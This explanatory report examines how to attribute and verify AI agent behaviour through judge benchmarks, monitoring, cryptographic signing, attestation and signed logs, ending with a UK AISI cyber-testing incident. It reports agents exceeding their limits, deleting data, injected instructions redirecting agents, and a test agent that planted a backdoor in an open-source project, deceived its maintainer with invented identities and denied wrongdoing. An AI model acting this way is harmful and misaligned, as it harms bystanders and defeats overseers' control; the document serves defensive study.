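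The gap between noticing harm and explaining it is widest in Li, Luo and colleagues' *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 artificial traces, about half of them unsafe. GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the unsafe traces, but it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. It chose the correct source of the danger 33.6% of the time from eight options, such as a malicious user, an injected instruction or the agent's own failure. It chose the correct description of what the agent had done wrong 13.5% of the time from 14 options.

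The second task was partly unfair, since people agreed with one another on only 67.3% of its labels. The first task is closer to what the security team wants to know about the reporting agent. GPT-5.4 identified 73.8% of the cases that came from a malicious user but almost none of those that came from a malicious tool. Training helps somewhat, as a much smaller model trained on agent traces reached 46.8% on identifying the source of the danger.

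### Broken rules and motives

Two judges that both look for harm can still disagree about what counts as harm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a test in which an AI can submit an override code that stops an emergency call, leaving a person to die. Under the paper's instructions, the judge should count submitting the code as harmful if the AI understood what it would do, and as harmless if the AI thought it would send help. The tool call and the death are the same in both cases, so the judge has to tell them apart by what the AI wrote, which may not accurately explain why it acted.

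A rule against submitting the code while someone is in danger would avoid this difficulty, because the AI would break it in either case. The reporting agent's company could similarly restrict uploads of customer data to a list of approved addresses. Software could check each upload against the list without estimating the probability of redirection or deciding what the agent wanted. This check would handle both versions of the example correctly, as long as someone had put the outside firm on the list.

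Somebody has to think of such rules first, though, and the rules treat very different events alike. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent deleted branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both to the model being "overeager", which is a claim about motive, but a misunderstanding alone would also explain the deleted branches.

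A count of bad motives is therefore harder to interpret than a count of broken rules. AINews reports that an OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can distinguish scheming from mistakes.

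Companies can't ignore motives altogether, because the right repair depends on them. If a web page redirected the reporting agent, the security team should block the page and check every other agent that has read it. If someone mistyped the address, correcting the settings is enough. But if the agent chose the address itself to get around a failed delivery, neither repair would stop it from trying something similar after the next failed delivery.

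## What does a cryptographic signature on an agent certify?

Before explaining why the reporting agent uploaded the customer table, the security team needs to know whether that agent was the version the team had approved. Someone may have edited the agent's standing instructions or replaced one of its tools. A log would record the instructions the agent received, but not whether anyone had approved them. Software companies have long used digital signatures to check that ordinary programs are the approved versions, and several groups are adapting the method to agents.

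### From signed programs to signed agents

To sign a program, a developer computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. Before running the program, the user's computer hashes its own copy and uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signature ties a file to its publisher before the program starts, but doesn't guarantee that any later output came from that program.

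With an agent, it isn't obvious which file to sign, because its behaviour depends on at least five things:

- the program that runs the agent's loop
- the standing instructions
- the tool definitions and the code behind them
- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
- settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is

Different people often control these parts and change them at different times. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, notes that a model's weights can change without notice and that developers track prompt versions separately from the model. A company could sign every release of its own program and still miss a change to the model it rents.

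Anyone who has a model's files can check them much as they would check a program. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. One signature can then cover the weights, the settings and the training data. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a tool that uses the format, the tool first checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with those in the manifest. NVIDIA describes signing each version of a model this way.

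An attacker can sign a tampered model with a different key, so the user has to know whose signature to expect. In the commands shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user therefore enters the publisher's identity when verifying a model.

Companies that rent a model over the internet never receive its files, so they can't hash them. In an Internet-Draft, Sharif warns that providers may substitute a less capable model without telling their customers, and proposes that providers sign every output with details of the model that produced it. Customers would still have to trust the provider to report those details truthfully.

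### The agent checksum

Many applications reach online services through OAuth 2.0, in which an authorisation server gives the application a token to show to each service. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that without changes to OAuth, an agent either reuses its user's token, so that the service can't tell the agent from the user, or gets a permanent key with overly broad access.

Goswami (2026), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, proposes an extension called Agentic JWT, after the JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens. An agent gets a token only if its configuration matches one that the company has registered. If Ruth's company used it for her expense agent, it would work like this:

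1. The company's software collects the agent's identifier, standing instructions and tool definitions, and optionally settings such as the model's name and temperature. It puts them in a standard form and hashes them. The result is the agent checksum.
2. The company sends the configuration to the authorisation server, which computes the checksum again and stores it.
3. When the agent needs the expense system, a library inside the agent's program recomputes the checksum from the current configuration. It sends this to the server with a list of the permissions the agent wants.
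4. The server compares the checksum with the latest one registered for that agent. If they differ, the server refuses the request, and the company has to register the new configuration before the agent can continue.
5. If they match, the server signs a token that contains the checksum, the permissions, the name of the service and the agent's public key. The token normally expires after five minutes.
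6. The expense system checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the permissions. It should also make the agent prove that it holds the private key that goes with the public key in the token, so that a thief can't use a stolen token.

Goswami reports that this adds about 4.3% to the cost of issuing an ordinary OAuth token.

If someone deleted a line from the expense agent's standing instructions, the checksum would change and the server would refuse the next token. But by default, the checksum covers each tool's name, description and parameters but not its code, so a programmer could make `add_expense_line` also send every receipt to an outside address without changing the checksum. A stricter option includes the code and ignores only comments and layout, so even changing `x + 1` to `x + 2` changes the checksum. However, the company then has to register the agent again after every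 real change to the code.

The checksum covers at most the model's name, so it stays the same if the provider changes the weights behind that name. It also doesn't cover Ruth's message or the hotel invoice, which is one reason a valid checksum doesn't establish what the agent is trying to do.

The server receives a checksum from a library on the agent's machine and never examines the running agent itself. An attacker who controlled that machine could therefore change the agent and keep sending the old checksum. Goswami lists a replaced library among the threats and calls for a cryptographic check on the library. But if that check also runs on the attacker's machine, the attacker may be able to fake it too.

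The server also rejects a new registration if its checksum is already in use, which is meant to stop impersonation. However, the checksum includes the agent's identifier, so a copy of the same instructions and tools under another identifier would have a different checksum and pass this check.

### Approved steps

A company can also register a workflow, which is a list of steps that agents must complete in order. In Goswami's example, one agent checks a project for vulnerable software and another plans a repair. A person approves the plan, and then a third agent applies the repair. The server won't issue a token for applying the repair unless the approval is among the completed steps.

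Ruth's company could similarly require her agent to get someone's approval before submitting any hotel claim, including the $190 and $70 lines. This protection is off by default, however, and the agent's side supplies the list of completed steps in the request. Goswami also wants the server to track the workflow's progress, because otherwise a compromised agent could claim an approval that nobody gave.

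Agentic JWT is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and the IETF's page for the first version shows no endorsement. The June 2026 version expires on 29 December unless Goswami renews it. The first version excludes "Model non-determinism or LLM safety" from what the protocol addresses.

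### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, the processor measures the program by hashing it as it loads, then signs the hash with a protected key. The service therefore doesn't have to trust the agent's own software to do the measuring. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to keep the rest of the machine from reading or changing what is inside.

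*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a way for agents to present this evidence to online services. The service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of known good values. It also checks the timestamp and looks for a random number issued for this request, so that a modified agent can't reuse evidence from before the change.

An attacker who altered the agent would now also have to defeat the hardware. Such hardware has been defeated before, and Grigor and colleagues warn that TEEs remain vulnerable to attacks that extract their keys. They estimate that running a program or model inside a TEE takes up to 1.3 times as long as running it normally. A company can run a model in a TEE on its own machines, but if it rents the model, the provider would have to set up the TEE.

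Attestation can prove that the right program started. It doesn't show which outputs came from that program unless the program also signs them with a key that never leaves the TEE.

### Binding Agent ID

Someone who steals an agent's signing key can run different code and still produce valid signatures. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the program itself as the agent's identity. The owner publishes a commitment to the program, such as its hash, on a blockchain, and the agent must then prove that its output came from that program.

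It does so with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Special software records the steps of the computation and turns them into a proof π, which anyone can check:

**Verify(vk, C, x, y, π) = accept**

Here vk is a public key for checking proofs, C is the commitment to the program, x is the public input and y is the output. If the check succeeds, the verifier can be confident that the committed program produced y from x and some private input. The verifier doesn't have to run the program again or see the private input.

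The agent first proves that the face in front of the camera matches its owner's, and then that its configuration matches the hash on the blockchain. After that, it produces a proof for each turn of its work. Each proof includes a check of the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder earlier turns without detection.

When the model runs on another company's computers, as it usually does, the design adds a proof that a response came from a named server, such as OpenAI's. The proofs therefore cover the software around the model but not the model's calculations.

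Lin and colleagues measured the costs on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Stage | Time to run the program | Time to create the proof | Time to check the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
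| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

If these trends continued, a run of 30 turns would need about 19 minutes to create its proofs, and the last proof would be about 8 MB. That might be acceptable for an agent that buys a laptop once a year, but probably not for one that files Ruth's receipts.

### Verifiable execution traces

Grigor and colleagues are mainly concerned with the host, meaning whoever controls the computer the agent runs on. A host can replace the model, or make up an output and attribute it to the agent. They cite cases of developers impersonating their own agents for financial gain.

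The VET system gives each agent an identity document that lists its model and tools, with a method of proof for each. Developers can therefore use a low-overhead method for one tool and a stronger one for another. An output counts as authentic if it appears in a trace whose parts all have valid proofs and fit together.

Grigor and colleagues favour a method called Web Proofs for rented models. The host and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the model's provider, so neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without being able to read it. The host can later reveal parts of the exchange while hiding others, such as passwords. A faster alternative is to send the exchange through a TEE that acts as a proxy and attests to what passed through. The proxy handles the text unencrypted, so this method is better suited to public data.

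The table shows how long a response took with each method, as a multiple of the time for a direct call:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 1.05× | 1.51× | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 1.09× | 1.37× | 3.67× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 1.02× | 1.16× | 1.93× |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.00× | 1.77× | 7.89× |
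| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.18× | 1.77× | 6.70× |

Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead of Web Proofs as typically less than three times that of a direct call. This holds for the first message, but by the 32nd it holds for only one of the five models. The overhead grows because each request includes the whole conversation so far, and summarising older messages would limit the increase.

Web Proofs still take far less computation than proving the model's own calculations. Grigor and colleagues estimate that such a proof would take 100 to 10,000 times as long as running the model. They cite one that took about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

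They also built a trading agent that fetches market data through a TEE proxy and uses Web Proofs for its decisions. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average, which hardly matters for an agent that trades only occasionally.

In Ruth's case, VET could show that the model produced the call entering $70 for "conference facilities", and that the company hosting her agent hadn't made it up.

However, VET doesn't stop a host from running the agent repeatedly and publishing only the result it likes. If a model recommends a certain trade in one run out of ten, a host that runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, with a valid proof. The host can also present an old proof as new, since the proofs have no reliable date. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge both problems. VET's guarantees also depend on an honest notary and an honest model provider.

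### Signed permission from the user

All these methods concern the agent or its outputs, but a user can also sign a statement of what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed extending OAuth and the related system OpenID Connect with a credential that lets a service see who delegated authority to an agent.

Such a credential matters more when agents give tasks to one another. *AIP* (2026) explains that agents using Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol describe themselves on "agent cards" that nobody else has to confirm. An agent that receives a task cannot verify that the sender was authorized to assign it.

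*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token meant to solve this. The token identifies the person who gave permission, records the task in ordinary language, and lists limits, such as which tools the agent may use and whether it may send data over the network. It expires after 24 hours by default. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry, and the signature covers all earlier entries, so any later change to the chain is detectable.

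Ruth's token could include her instruction to ask before claiming more than $200 a night. If the company later disputed that instruction, the signature would be good evidence of it. But it wouldn't have stopped the claim, because HDP records limits without enforcing them.

HDP also can't detect when an agent adds a valid entry that misdescribes what it is doing. In the first version, every signature uses the token issuer's key, so a valid entry doesn't prove which agent wrote it.

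Other designs require permission for each action. In *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, Coetzee (2026) proposes short-lived tokens that each authorise one declared action, so that a hijacked agent doesn't keep all the powers of its role. Another draft, hosted by the IETF (2026), describes a token called OASNT. The user's device signs a statement that a particular person approved an action, together with the description that the person saw on the screen. With a token like this, Ruth would have seen "conference facilities, $70" before the agent could submit it, but she would have had to read and approve every line.

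Payment mandates are a compromise in which the user approves limits in advance and the agent can spend within them. With Verifiable Intent, the Mastercard and Google standard, a shop can check the payment against those limits, which is much easier than checking an action against a sentence in ordinary language.

### Signed logs

A signature can also protect the record of what an agent did. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

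**hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)**

If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, every hash from the 40th onward changes. A person who controls the computer could recalculate them all, so the log's keeper signs the latest hash and stores a copy elsewhere. The stored copy also reveals whether anyone has deleted entries from the end.

The idea comes from research on timestamping documents, and a related system now protects public records of website certificates. Makers of agent-monitoring software have been slow to adopt it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven such products in June 2026 and found none that could prove its stored traces were unaltered.

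His own system, NovaFabric, signs the record of a whole run, adds a timestamp and enters it in a log that only allows additions. It detected all three kinds of tampering he tested. It also recorded every expected call to a model or an MCP tool, but on average it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence each test scenario required, and a signature can't reveal events that the software never recorded.

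A signature also can't be used to detect a false record if the key holder signed it, so the agent should have no access to the key.

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) try to make missing entries less likely by separating the agent from the credentials it needs to act. A gateway allows or refuses each action, and only a separate component has the credentials to carry it out. A recorder signs an entry before the action takes effect. If the gateway refuses an action and the log still shows an effect, the log fails verification. If the agent can find another set of credentials, however, it can act without leaving an entry. In a prototype on one machine, these checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task and 4.4% to a batch of tasks running at once.

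Few agents on the market used signatures of any kind when researchers compiled the 2025 AI Agent Index. According to Dalugoda, the index found that only one of 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. One signature may not be enough in any case. *InterSAGE* (2026) argues that a decision to trust an agent depends on its developer, code, operator and circumstances together, and a key normally represents only one of these. The following table lists what each method can prove if its keys are safe and its hardware works as intended:

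| Signed or proved data | Who signs or creates the proof | What a valid result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Program file | The developer | The developer approved this file, and nobody has changed it since |
| Model files | The model's publisher | The weights and other listed files match those the publisher signed |
| Agentic JWT token | The authorisation server | The server recently received a checksum matching the registered one, and granted these permissions |
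| Remote attestation | The processor | This program loaded in a protected part of the processor |
| Binding Agent ID proof | The agent's computer, using a zero-knowledge proof instead of a signature | The committed program produced this output from its inputs |
| Web Proof in VET | The notary | This exchange with the named server took place |
| Delegation token or payment mandate | The user, or an issuer acting for the user | The holder of the key authorised this task or payment within the stated limits |
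| Action log | The log's keeper | Nobody without the key has changed the recorded entries since the keeper signed them |

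## Why can a correctly signed agent still act against its instructions?

If the reporting agent that uploaded the customer data passed every check in the table, the security team would know that it was the approved agent, but the upload could still be a theft.

### Code integrity and intent

*AI Identity* explains why, with an argument that rests on two premises:

1. A signature or attestation covers an agent's code and configuration.
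2. An agent's conduct also depends on what it reads while it runs.

An agent's conduct can therefore change while every check on it still succeeds. In *AI Identity*'s example, an agent with database access reads something containing hidden instructions to steal records. The protected part of the processor still runs exactly the program the company loaded, and the agent can still produce a valid proof that it had permission to open the database, but neither fact is evidence that it didn't steal the records.

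The same thing happens if a web page redirects the reporting agent. The page isn't part of the agent's configuration, so the checksum stays the same and the server issues a token as usual. In the earlier example, 2% of runs involved redirection. If nobody has altered the agent, then

**P(checksum matches | redirected) = P(checksum matches | not redirected) = 1**

and by Bayes' rule the probability of redirection is still 2% after the check.

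Zhou (2026) explains in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* why a signed checksum can't simply cover everything the model reads. He separates an agent's capabilities (its model, tools and permissions) from its context (the conversation, memories and other material that changes from task to task). Capabilities change rarely enough for someone to approve each change. A hash that included the context would change with every message and never match an approved one, so Zhou leaves the context out.

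A company could accept only signed documents. That would keep out pages planted by strangers, but a customer who signs a complaint may be the attacker.

An agent can also depart from its instructions without any attacker. ZITADEL's *AI agents don’t need to break in* describes a case from February 2026 in which a safety researcher asked an agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete. When the session grew too long, the software summarised it, and the summary omitted the instruction not to act. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails. Its access had not changed, and a checksum over its configuration would have matched throughout.

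Ordinary signed programs have a milder form of this problem. In 2013, Microsoft patched a flaw that had let attackers add malicious code to parts of a signed program that the signature didn't cover. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) reports that attackers have since made legitimate vendors' software load malware without stealing any keys, and concludes that a valid signature from a trusted company no longer shows what the company's software will do.

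How much a signature reveals about an agent depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only read one table and send reports to one address, the approved configuration rules out most kinds of misconduct. If it can run any command, Zhou points out, the certificate can correctly record that ability without indicating which commands the agent will run.

*AI Identity* considers two partial remedies. The first attaches rules of conduct to the agent's identity, so that a breach triggers a repair or a shutdown. These rules can block particular harms, such as uploads to unapproved addresses, but an agent with a bad aim can follow all of them. The second derives a signal from the model's internal activity to confirm which model produced an output. The signal doesn't show whether hostile text influenced the model.

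### Signed malware

A signature shows that somebody approved an agent, but that person may have missed something or may be the attacker. Suppose the skill for checking citations had already contained the instruction to run `sync_cache.sh` when a company signed it. The signature would have been valid every time the script stole a user's keys.

Windows programs provide a long record of such failures. A developer who wants to sign one normally buys a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that is supposed to check the developer's identity. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected about 3.2 million malicious files that carried signatures. Many had invalid signatures or were merely unwanted programs, such as adware, but 228,206 were clearly harmful programs signed with certificates from public authorities.

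The researchers could establish how the attackers had obtained the certificate for only about 5% of these programs. In those cases, the attackers had used stolen keys for 7,010 programs, posed as a real company or person for 2,933, and invented one for 1,071. The collection shows that attackers can get valid signatures in large numbers, but because it contains only malicious files, it doesn't show how likely a signed program is to be harmful.

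The owner of a stolen key may not notice the theft. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, identified 72 certificates that attackers had probably compromised. Eight of the publishers confirmed that their certificates had been compromised, and five of those eight hadn't known.

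An attacker doesn't always need to steal the signing key. Kim and colleagues also studied malware that infected developers' computers and copied itself into the programs they were building, which the developers then signed and distributed. They found that variants of it could spread from 180 developers' machines to 93,016 others. A company that signs its agents' tools automatically could also sign infected ones without knowing it.

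Authorities can revoke a certificate once someone discovers the abuse, but they had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that Zhao and colleagues found on malware. Of the 228,206 harmful programs, 91,346 still passed Microsoft's signature check, partly because a Windows signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after its certificate expires.

Agentic JWT can give agents better protection because its tokens are short-lived. An agent has to keep requesting new ones, so the company can cut off a compromised agent by refusing its next request. But this works only after somebody notices the compromise. Until then, a thief with the server's own signing key could keep making valid tokens.

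### Rented models and repeated runs

Customers can't hash a rented model, so Zhou's certificates cover only a public description of it, such as its name and version. The certificates stay valid if the provider changes the model but not the description.

He proposes to detect such changes by replay. A verifier gives the declared model the recorded input again and compares the new output with the old one. This requires a model that gives similar answers to the same input, so Zhou measured how similar they are. He gave nine models from seven companies the same prompts several times, covering six kinds of task. He set the temperature to 0, which tells a model to choose the likeliest next fragment of text every time. He then compared pairs of answers character by character:

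**match = positions with the same character / length of the longer answer**

| Model | Average match between its answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The measure exaggerates the differences, because one extra word near the start of an answer puts nearly every later character out of position, even if the rest is identical. When Zhou measured the overlap in words, the average match between a model's own answers rose from 0.538 to 0.710. He also sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that can pass requests for an open model to different hosts, so some of the variation may come from the hosts. He compared text, so the results don't show how often an agent would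 take a different action.

An agent can behave differently from run to run even when its approved configuration stays the same. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain task in 1% of runs. A company that tested it on that task 100 times before signing would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

Variation also makes replay a weaker check on the provider. At the best cut-off for the character match, the miss rate and false alarm rate for a single comparison add up to about 43%. For prose, Zhou suggests accepting any match score of at least 0.10, but answers from two different models score 0.114 on average, so a substitute model could often pass.

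Repeating the test helps. If a model passes n independent replays without a failure, the verifier can be 99% confident that the share of similar prompts on which it would fail is no more than

**ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)**

With 200 passes, ε is 2.3%. This is useful against a provider that has swapped in a cheaper model for everyone. It is less useful against an attacker whose altered model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, because 200 tests would probably miss that prompt. To avoid detection, the attacker would also have to keep the model's other answers nearly unchanged, which may be difficult. Zhou trained hidden triggers into three small open models, and replays with ten prompts detected about 99% of the altered versions, mostly because the training had changed their answers even to ordinary prompts.

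Replaying every task also roughly doubles the computation and requires the provider to keep the old version of the model available.

### Who computes the checksum?

Agentic JWT relies on the agent's own machine to report the checksum accurately, and Zhou describes a similar weakness in certificates. A compromised agent with a valid certificate can secretly run another model and sign the output as its own. The certificate and signature are both genuine, so only a replay or hardware attestation would reveal the switch.

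The usual solution is for something other than the agent to do the measuring. *AI Identity* describes SPIRE, software that issues short-lived credentials to programs. A separate process on the machine first checks the requesting program's properties, such as its user account and the hash of its container image, so one program can't get another's credential just by asking for it. But if an attacker controls the whole machine, that separate process is also at risk, and the company needs hardware attestation.

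Neither method prevents duplication. *AI Identity* warns that someone can run hundreds of copies of an agent with the same credential. If the copies also share a log, an investigator may not be able to tell which one uploaded the table.

### Updates that break the match

Any change to an approved tool, even a harmless bug fix, breaks the match. For an agent with ten tools that each change weekly, Zhou estimates about 520 new certificates a year. He calls this negligible because each one takes less than 100 microseconds to process. But a person reviewing each change would get ten requests a week, nearly all harmless, and would probably learn to approve them without looking, so an attacker's change would get a valid signature too.

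Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and cover a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. This saves reviewers work but accepts new code that nobody at the company has examined. It may be better to renew automatically, after automated tests, when only the version number changes, and to have a person review any update that adds a tool or widens a permission. *AI Identity* recommends something similar, reserving the strictest checks for high-risk decisions. However, only the tests could catch a malicious update that keeps the same permissions.

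### What a valid signature is worth

Despite these limits, signing is the most direct way to check whether someone has replaced part of an agent. Zhou built a research assistant from five cooperating agents and attacked it in seven ways, including adding a tool, replacing a tool's code, switching the model and altering the log. His system detected all seven attacks, while ordinary OAuth and OpenTelemetry logs detected none because neither compares an agent's current tools and model with an approved list. His system also raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs and added about 10 milliseconds to a task of about a minute.

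Zhou chose attacks that his system was designed to catch, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle others. None of the seven was a prompt injection. When he considered injections separately, using recorded attacks on another research assistant, his system could only help an investigator trace them afterwards.

Ruling out substitution leaves fewer explanations to investigate. Suppose that before checking the reporting agent, the security team thinks there is a 20% chance that someone altered it, a 30% chance that hidden text redirected an unaltered agent, and a 50% chance of an ordinary mistake or a legitimate delivery. If a valid check excludes alteration, the chance of hidden text rises to 37.5% and the chance of a mistake or legitimate delivery rises to 62.5%. The check doesn't help the team choose between these two explanations, but the team can stop searching for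 an intruder who changed the agent's files.

Signatures also help settle who is responsible. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, who gives an AI assistant the login to her frequent flyer account to watch fares. One night it redeems 120,000 miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account, but the airline can confirm only that someone redeemed the miles. Indicio, which sells digital credentials, proposes tying each agent to a verified person and the authority that person gave it. The airline could then tell Sarah's authorised agent from an impostor using her password, but not whether her agent had misunderstood her husband or obeyed a hidden instruction.

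Without signatures, it is often hard to establish even which agent is acting. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a test by the security company DataDome in which agents with false identities got through on roughly 80% of websites. It also cites a survey in which 46% of technical leaders said they still used shared keys for their agents. When several agents share a key, a log of its use can't show which of them acted.

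For questions about intent, the greatest benefit may be that investigators know which system to test. They can restore the reporting agent's approved instructions and tools, then run it repeatedly on the same web page with and without the hidden text. If the agent uploads the table in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the text is almost certainly the cause. A single run of each kind would be much weaker evidence because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If investigators didn't know which version had been running, a difference between the original run and the new ones might be due to a different version.

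Zhou's log supports this kind of test because the sender of each message signs a hash of it. So a compromised agent can't later invent a different input to make its output look innocent, unless the sender is compromised too.

### Identity or intent first?

Some security specialists conclude that signing must come first. Security Point Break's *You Wouldn’t Run Unsigned Code*, by an executive at the certificate company Keyfactor, argues that probabilistic checks, such as injection detectors, are valuable only when added to signatures that prove who authorised an instruction and that nobody has altered or replayed it. The article concedes that attackers can hijack even a perfectly identified agent.

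The argument that other checks depend on signatures is strongest for monitoring. A model that judges an agent's log can be misled if the agent can edit it. Estimates of how often ordinary runs upload files come from old logs, and they may no longer apply if someone has since changed the agent's instructions. Signatures can show which logs belong to the current version. But the dependence is only partial, because an injection detector can find hidden text in an invoice whether or not anyone has signed the agent.

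Signed prompts don't guarantee protection against injection, although Security Point Break claims they do. Software can refuse an unsigned command sent directly to the agent. But Ruth's agent also has to read her hotel invoice, and the signature on her message doesn't stop the model from following instructions in the invoice.

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, takes the opposite view. She objects that the identity layer the web is building for agents will show a website who is visiting but not whether to let them in. One part of that layer is Web Bot Auth, which lets automated programs sign each request to a website, so the site can check which service sent it without relying on the name the program gives (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). After an IETF meeting about such standards, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that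 she was still wondering why people want to identify agents.

A proposal from the internet company Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which makes identity technology, gives one answer. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* explains it using the example of a human assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three. If the bank knew which client was behind each request, it could ban the right one without working out what Ezra was trying to do.

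Reyzelman is right that this doesn't settle whether a particular request is safe to grant. But a website has much less evidence of a visiting agent's aim than whoever runs the agent, because the website has little to go on beyond the requests themselves.

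## What did the evidence show when a test agent attacked a real software project?

In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing attacked strangers on the internet. AISI had the agent's prompt, its tool calls, its written reasoning and access to the same model for further tests, but still needed almost three months to reach a tentative view of why the agent attacked.

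### The incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs that tested how well seven AI models could break into computers. The runs used two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practice attacks. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data called a flag. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

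In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that 17 against 2 is a count, not a rate. One agent took most of the actions, and AISI's report doesn't establish that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Counting runs instead of actions prevents one agent from skewing the comparison. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%), though the test conditions may still have differed.

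In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise, found an open-source project whose name happened to match a keyword, and wrongly concluded that the project could give it a way into the range. It then submitted a change to the project containing hidden malicious code and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

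### What the prompt, the records and a signature could show

The prompt asked the agent to attack only AISI's own range. Nobody had told it to target the project or its maintainer. A detector for hacking requests would probably have flagged all 122 runs, so it couldn't have picked out the 10 that went wrong.

AISI also hadn't told the agent not to deceive outsiders or use the internet against them, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. They might have made a large difference, since explicit limits nearly eliminated attacks outside the exercise in AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra.

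A careful reading of the prompts could have revealed one warning sign: in some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going outside the intended limits. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents went outside those limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

As in the Hugging Face incident, some of the relevant text appeared after the test had started. In public messages, one agent offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

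On the morning of 28 July, network monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious change and stopped all the runs within an hour. They then used software and expert reviewers to check the transcripts of every run for other unsanctioned actions.

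By then, the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. General security monitoring caught it, and there was no monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and changes to how AISI designs evaluations.

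An integrity check would presumably have passed, because none of the published accounts describes tampering with the model or the software around it. AISI itself had switched off the classifiers, so a signed configuration would have recorded them as off. If the faulty prompts were the versions staff had approved, their checksums would have matched too. Passing the check would have ruled out a replaced model, but it would not have explained the attack.

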